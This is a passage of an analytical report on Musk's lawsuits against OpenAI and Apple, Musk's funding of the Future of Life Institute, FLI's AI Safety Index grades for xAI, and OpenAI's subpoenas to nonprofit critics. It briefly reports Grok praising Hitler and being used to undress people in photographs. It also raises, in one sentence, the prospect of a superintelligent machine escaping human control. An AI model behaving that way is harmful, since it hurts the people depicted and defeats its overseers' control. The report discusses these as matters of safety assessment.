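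The Musk companies dropped their claims against Apple in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) noted that their filing gave no explanation and didn't mention a settlement. But there was one, and OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see it. OpenAI argued that the terms might undermine the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. If Apple had agreed to offer Grok on iPhones, for example, the Musk companies would find it harder to argue that ChatGPT's place there still kept Grok out. The court held that the settlement wasn't relevant to the case against OpenAI and kept it confidential, as Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reported. Judge Pittman had planned to try the case in a session starting on 19 October 2026, according to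 MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements* (2025). The trial is now due in March 2027.

A company may sue a competitor that it thinks has broken the law, and antitrust law relies partly on such suits. These cases show that Musk's companies use the courts to compete with OpenAI. They make it harder to believe that competition played no part in his claim about the charity, though they don't show that the claim was a pretext.

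### Why did the jury hear so little about AI risk?

If Musk sued to protect humanity from careless AI development, the trial was a poor place to argue about that danger. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety of AI" or on whether the technology had harmed society, Piedmont Exedra reported.

She said this while discussing the testimony of Stuart Russell, one of Musk's expert witnesses. Russell had written a report on AI safety, and OpenAI had asked the judge to exclude his testimony as unreliable. She refused most of that request but barred him from giving an opinion on how likely a catastrophe or human extinction was, Local News Matters reported. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo nevertheless prepared a slide for Russell's testimony that referred to the risk of a catastrophic event, and OpenAI objected that this broke the ruling. "This is a real risk. We all could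 die," Molo argued, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. The judge kept the limits in place.

Her ruling made sense for the two claims before the jury, because the odds of extinction don't affect whether Musk attached conditions to his gifts or whether he sued in time. Jurors who had just heard a famous scientist estimate those odds might also have found it hard to focus on a filing deadline. But there was a reasonable argument for admitting some of this testimony, since OpenAI's charitable purpose was to develop AI for the public's benefit. If the pursuit of profit makes a laboratory less careful, that could help show that it has strayed from such a purpose. The judge left some room for that argument by admitting most of Russell's evidence.

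Molo's persistence is weak evidence that Musk was sincere. A lawyer would want the jury to hear about extinction if he thought it would help him win, whether or not his client truly feared it.

Russell's 2015 grant came from Musk's gift to FLI, but this is only a weak reason to suspect him of favoring Musk as a witness. A panel chose the grant winners without Musk, Russell was already an eminent researcher, and eleven years had passed. His views on AI risk are his own and well known, and he has applied them to the whole industry as readily as to OpenAI.

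Jurors heard some testimony about the dangers of AI from other witnesses, including Musk, who raised the prospect of superhuman AI. Protesters outside the courthouse denounced both Musk and Altman. But the court made no finding about whether OpenAI neglected safety or whether xAI is safer.

### What do mixed motives change?

| Evidence | Motive it supports | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's complaints about OpenAI in 2020 and 2022 | Charity | Fairly strong, because xAI didn't exist yet |
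| Support from former employees and nonprofits | Charity | Strong on whether the complaint was reasonable, weak on his motive |
| Request that damages go to the charity | Charity | Moderate, because it came late and left xAI's advantage in place |
| OpenAI's decision to keep nonprofit control | Charity | Weak, because it concerns the suit's effect and had other causes |
| The $97.4 billion bid | Competition | Strong, because xAI was one of the buyers |
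| xAI's claims and separate lawsuits | Competition | Strong on rivalry, moderate on why he sued over the charity |
| The for-profit plan of 2017 | Competition | Moderate, because he had no rival laboratory then |
| California's refusal to join | Competition | Weak, because Bonta had his own negotiations |
| The distillation testimony | Competition | Weak, because it concerns how xAI trains Grok |

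The evidence of a competitive motive is stronger overall, especially from 2025 onwards. But the earlier evidence that Musk was unhappy with OpenAI for reasons of his own still counts, and neither motive shows whether he was right.

Even if Musk sued to hinder a competitor, his claim for breach of charitable trust could still have been valid. It depended on what he gave, on what terms, and what OpenAI did with it. He didn't have to prove that his motives for suing were good. He lost because he missed the filing deadline, which would have applied whatever his motives were.

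Selfish plaintiffs can be useful, because attorneys general can't investigate every charity, and most donors and former employees couldn't pay for years of litigation against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Musk could, and the evidence his lawsuit made public, such as Brockman's journal and OpenAI's terms with Microsoft, has helped outsiders judge how the charity behaved. But a plaintiff who is also a competitor may ask for whatever hurts the defendant most, or accept a settlement that helps his own company and not the charity.

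Motive matters a good deal when a court chooses a remedy, because a judge has wide discretion over orders such as removing a chief executive or unwinding a company, and may reasonably ask who would benefit. OpenAI's defence of unclean hands, which the jury never reached, would have put Musk's own conduct at issue. Motive also affects how far to trust a witness. Musk had no written agreement setting out his conditions, so part of his case rested on his memory of what he had been promised, and his competing company stood to gain if the court accepted his account.

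OpenAI's counterclaims depend much more directly on the purpose of the bid. Musk tried to have them dismissed, but in August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI pursue claims for unfair competition and for interfering with its business relationships. California law generally protects people from being sued over what they say as part of a lawsuit. She decided that promoting the bid in the media was too far removed from arguing a case in court to be protected, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). At that stage she had to assume that OpenAI's allegations were true, so she didn't find that the bid was a sham. Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (2026) reported that, after the May 2026 verdict, Musk's lawyers were preparing for a possible second phase of the case. If OpenAI presses its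 counterclaims there, it will have to prove what Musk was trying to do when he offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets.

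## Did Musk's money influence AI safety organisations?

Musk's money helped determine which AI safety research was done in the field's early years, but there is little sign that it later bought him lenient treatment. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which received his 2015 gift, has had a far larger donor since 2021, and the experts it recruits to assess AI companies have given xAI poor grades every time. Those grades are not evidence against the broader charge, made by some critics, that rich people who shared Musk's outlook chose what the field would worry about.

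### How much FLI depended on Musk

FLI was a volunteer-run organisation less than a year old when Musk made the 2015 gift. He paid for most of its first grant round and all of its second. FLI remained small, with revenue of $482,479 in 2020, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles nonprofits.

In 2021 the Musk Foundation gave FLI $4 million, according to a tax filing reported by the journalist Sophie Alexander (2022) in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*. That was more than eight times FLI's revenue in 2020, but only 2.5% of the roughly $160 million the foundation gave away in 2021. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million the same year, 166 times as much as Musk.

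FLI lost $123.6 million on selling assets in 2021, according to its tax filing on ProPublica, probably because the cryptocurrency fell in value before FLI could sell it. It still ended the year with $537.1 million, enough to last more than 30 years without another donation if it kept spending $16.1 million a year, as it did in 2021.

Musk gave 0.6% of the donations FLI received in 2021, and about 85% of the $4.7 million that did not come from Buterin. When FLI published the pause letter in March 2023, Reuters relied on an EU register of lobbyists and described the Musk Foundation as FLI's main funder. That is roughly right for 2021 only if Buterin's gift is left out.

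| Year | All contributions to FLI | From Buterin or the endowment | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $665.8 million | About $4.7 million, including Musk's $4 million |
| 2022 | $21,898 | None | $21,898 |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $4.25 million | $624,714 |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $21.05 million | $86,620 |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $45.2 million | $36,821 |

The 2022 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*. FLI paid out $372.7 million in grants that year, so most of the money left its accounts.

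The later rows require some calculation. Nearly all the contributions for 2023 and 2024 in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Audited Financial Statements* are donated investments. Subtracting these leaves amounts that match what FLI has separately described as its income from donors, including about $85,000 in 2024. FLI says its endowment covered the rest of its spending.

The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that almost all the money FLI received in 2025 came from one donor, the Lightcone Foundation. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board, and FLI says its endowment covered the shortfall that year too. Lightcone therefore very probably holds what is left of Buterin's gift. In the German parliament's lobby register, FLI described Lightcone's money as an unrestricted donation (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026).

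FLI spent $79.9 million from 2023 to 2025. Even if Musk had secretly given every dollar in the table's last column for those years, he would have covered less than 1% of that spending. So FLI had no financial need to please him when it wrote the pause letter or afterwards.

FLI depends heavily on Buterin's money instead of Musk's, but this is safer because Buterin can't use the gift to threaten FLI. He made it without conditions and can't take it back. The drawback is that an organisation living off an endowment doesn't have to persuade anyone that its work is worth funding.

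### Musk's advisory role and FLI's rules

Musk advised FLI as well as funding it. He was on its Scientific Advisory Board in March 2022, and Alexander still described him as an adviser that December. Three months later, Musk registered xAI. It isn't clear when his advisory role ended.

An adviser has no vote at FLI, where a board of five directors oversees its policy positions. But FLI listens to its advisers, and people are usually slower to criticise someone they know. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, defended Musk's sincerity in 2023 when others accused him of wanting a pause so that he could catch up. Tegmark may have believed Musk was sincere, but an advisory role could encourage this sort of favour even without donations.

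FLI has since distanced itself from Musk's company. On its website's *Finances* page, FLI says it takes no money from large technology companies or from companies trying to build AGI, and it names Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI". An earlier version of the page had the general rule but did not name either company. xAI became SpaceXAI only in July 2026, so FLI must have added the names after that.

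The rule applies to companies but not to their owners, so as written it would let FLI accept another gift from Musk himself or from his foundation.

Jaan Tallinn, a director of FLI since it began, has the most obvious power of any of its donors. FLI used to say that donors did not influence its positions "with the exception of" Tallinn. It now says that he is bound by the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other four directors, and that no other donor influences its positions. It also says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Outsiders can't check these assurances, though FLI does disclose Tallinn's influence.

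### What Musk's foundation has funded since

The Musk Foundation's latest public tax return, its 2024 *Return of Private Foundation*, shows that the foundation gave away $474.3 million that year. None of the recipients listed was an AI safety organisation.

| Recipient | Amount in 2024 | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation, a school charity with the same postal address | $370 million | School operations and programmes |
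| Fidelity Charitable | $35 million | Support of public charities |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | $1.5 million | Research programmes |
| All other recipients | About $68 million | Health, disaster relief, education and other causes |

Two of these entries could include some support for AI safety. Musk has used Fidelity Charitable before to pass money to OpenAI, and the return doesn't show where this $35 million went next. If all of it went to AI safety, it would be about 7% of the foundation's giving. The MIT grant could have paid for almost any kind of science. Tegmark is one of about a thousand professors there, so his position is not a reason to think the grant funded AI safety.

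The foundation could easily afford to give more. It held $14.7 billion at the end of 2024, and a second gift of $10 million would have used less than 0.1% of that. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, writes that Musk has little interest in ordinary philanthropy and believes he can do more good by leaving his money in his companies. By Isaacson's account, Musk sees those companies as working on AI safety among other things, which would make xAI a replacement for his donations.

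This makes it unlikely that Musk is now steering AI safety groups through grants. But a small organisation hoping for a grant might still hesitate to attack a man whose foundation has billions to give away. FLI has less reason to hesitate than most because it has an endowment.

### How FLI's experts graded xAI

FLI publishes the AI Safety Index, a report card on the safety practices of leading AI companies. If Musk's donations had bought favourable treatment from FLI, it ought to show in the Index.

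For the latest edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected evidence on 37 points in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They used public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each point mattered. FLI averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas.

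| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F |

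In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 safety assessment of AI companies, only Meta did worse than xAI, which the United Nations University described as "scraping a D-". Tegmark said at the time that the assessment's purpose was "not to shame anybody", in an interview quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

By December 2025 xAI had risen to fourth of eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). That rank is weak evidence of favouritism, even though Grok had praised Hitler and xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report that year. xAI scored only 1.17 out of a possible 4.3, and the next three companies were within 0.15 points of it. xAI was also the only company to get an F for current harms, weeks before users began using Grok to undress people in photographs.

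In July 2026 xAI fell to seventh of nine companies with a score of 0.65, narrowly missing a D-, which is worth 0.7. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and found that nothing in xAI's procedures tied its risk thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. FLI listed signs of progress at six companies, but none at xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral.

| Area | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
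|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- |
| Current harms | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance | D | F |
| Information sharing | C | D |

Some of this drop may come from xAI's decision not to return the survey. Returning it counts towards the information sharing grade, and the survey also asks about whistleblower protections, which count towards governance. xAI's grade fell furthest in these two areas. FLI also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the experts couldn't consider the safety reports for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, which were better than xAI's earlier ones.

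xAI wasn't the only company going backwards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported from the same edition that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still finished far ahead of xAI.

### What the grades prove about independence

An organisation trying to please Musk would be unlikely to publish an F for his company. The grade is stronger evidence because some people involved had reasons to favour him. The panellist Stuart Russell had won a grant from the 2015 gift and appeared as an expert witness for Musk two months before the report came out. Another panellist, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which had supported Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's conversion. xAI still failed the area covering current harms, although some of the tests came from the Center for AI Safety, whose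 director has advised xAI.

FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so we don't know how Russell or Revanur marked xAI. Either could have graded it generously and been outweighed by the other reviewers. OpenAI might reasonably question whether two people who had helped Musk's side should be grading it. But OpenAI came second, so there is no obvious sign that they treated it unfairly.

The grades are a limited test of Musk's influence. They date from 2024 onwards, long after FLI stopped needing his money, so they are weak evidence of how it would have treated him in 2016, when he was paying for its grants. We also don't know how a panel with no links to Musk would have graded xAI, and it might have failed the company a year earlier.

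FLI also has more influence over the result than the use of outside experts suggests. It chooses the criteria, gathers the evidence and picks the panel. One criterion is whether a company has endorsed a statement FLI organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. A company that disagrees with FLI about this loses credit even if its products are safe. That bias has nothing to do with Musk's donations, and it works against owners of companies trying to build superintelligence, including Musk.

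### Did rich donors choose the field's worries?

Donors can shape a field by funding people who already agree with them, without asking anyone for a favour. This is the main complaint of a group of AI researchers who think the field worries about the wrong things.

FLI's pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Two days after the press covered the letter, four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply. They objected that the letter focused on imaginary future machines and ignored harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few firms. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media. They also linked the letter's priorities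 to longtermism, the view that protecting people who may live in the far future is one of the most important moral aims of our time.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the argument in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements share many members, and most expect technology to transform or surpass humanity. Gebru and Torres trace them back to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that they inspired both the race to build AGI and the effort to make it safe. In their account, a few very rich believers paid for both, which made AGI look inevitable and drew money and talent away from people studying present harms. They would prefer engineers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which others can test properly.

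Musk fits this description well. He wants to settle Mars, founded a company that puts implants in brains, and in 2022 called a book on longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill a close match for his own philosophy. Within about four years, he invested in DeepMind, paid for safety research and co-founded OpenAI. The largest award from his 2015 gift went to a centre led by Nick Bostrom, whose work had helped inspire longtermism. Because Musk was for a time one of the field's largest donors, his money could affect which ideas received attention even if he gave no orders.

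FLI has answered parts of this. Tegmark told Reuters in 2023 that people should take both the short-term and long-term risks of AI seriously. He also said that FLI cited researchers for particular points and didn't mean to suggest that they supported the letter. FLI's record partly supports his first point. Some of its 2015 grants went to work on autonomous weapons and legal liability for robots, and its index now includes nine points under current harms and four under existential safety, although the two areas have equal weight in the final score.

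James Hughes and Eli Sennesh rejected the idea of a single bundle in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They argued that the critics had grouped people with very different politics, including left-wing transhumanists, and made them look like a coordinated movement. The objection has some force in Musk's case. He and FLI may both fear superintelligence, but he is trying to build it, while FLI wants to prohibit it for now.

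The order of events also counts against the idea that Musk's money created these beliefs. Bostrom had been writing about existential risk for over a decade before Musk read *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Musk's money came after that. The source of a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. If a machine smarter than people could escape their control, that would be a problem even if a billionaire had paid everyone who first studied it.

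Only the critics' claim about attention holds up. Musk's money let some researchers study how to control future AI when hardly anyone else would pay for it, and he offered nothing on the same scale to researchers who studied the harms of existing systems. This influence was greatest from 2015 to about 2017. The complaint now applies more strongly to Buterin, whose single donation was almost 50 times as large as Musk's two gifts to FLI combined.

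### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Suspicion that Musk was funding them caused some nonprofits more trouble than his money did. In 2025 OpenAI used its lawsuit with Musk to demand documents from groups that had criticised its restructuring. At least seven said they had received subpoenas, according to Particle News, and six of them were not involved in the lawsuit.

Encode was the exception, because it had backed Musk in court. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served Encode with two subpoenas in early August 2025, one of them addressed personally to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Subpoenas also went to the San Francisco Foundation, a charity; the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies; and CANI, another advocacy group.

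OpenAI wanted donor information and every communication that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. It also demanded that the Midas Project disclose all its funding sources, including the date and amount of each donation, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors, The Decoder reported. He pointed out that Encode had taken Musk's side early on. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the groups kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them", according to the San Francisco Standard, as cited by The Decoder.

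OpenAI could fairly ask whether Musk was also paying for a campaign against it, since he had funded AI safety work before, was suing the company, and had led a bid for its assets that February. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI needed the name of every donor to a group that had stayed out of the case.

Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation all denied receiving money from Musk. Calvin said the documents OpenAI wanted from him about Musk and Meta didn't exist, Gizmodo reported. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the group had also never spoken to Musk and had publicly described xAI as so badly run that it made OpenAI look saintly.

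These denials are fairly credible, because the groups made them while OpenAI had a legal means of exposing a lie. OpenAI has also published much of the evidence from its dispute with Musk, including some that embarrassed its own leaders. It would have had strong reason to publish proof that he was secretly funding its critics, but none has come to light. Encode's founder also later sat on the panel that gave xAI an F, which fits poorly with the idea that Encode was working for Musk. However, the denials cover only these three groups and are not evidence about who funds the others.

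The subpoenas caused problems even for groups with nothing to disclose. Johnston said that insurers had refused to sell the Midas Project a policy because of the news coverage, and other groups complained that the legal work slowed them down. Some of OpenAI's own employees publicly questioned the tactic.

A small nonprofit can't easily disprove a suspicion that Musk's money influenced it. FLI can point to audited accounts and a large endowment, but a group that depends on a few private donations may be able to prove that none came from Musk only by naming its donors, some of whom may have given on the understanding that they would stay anonymous.
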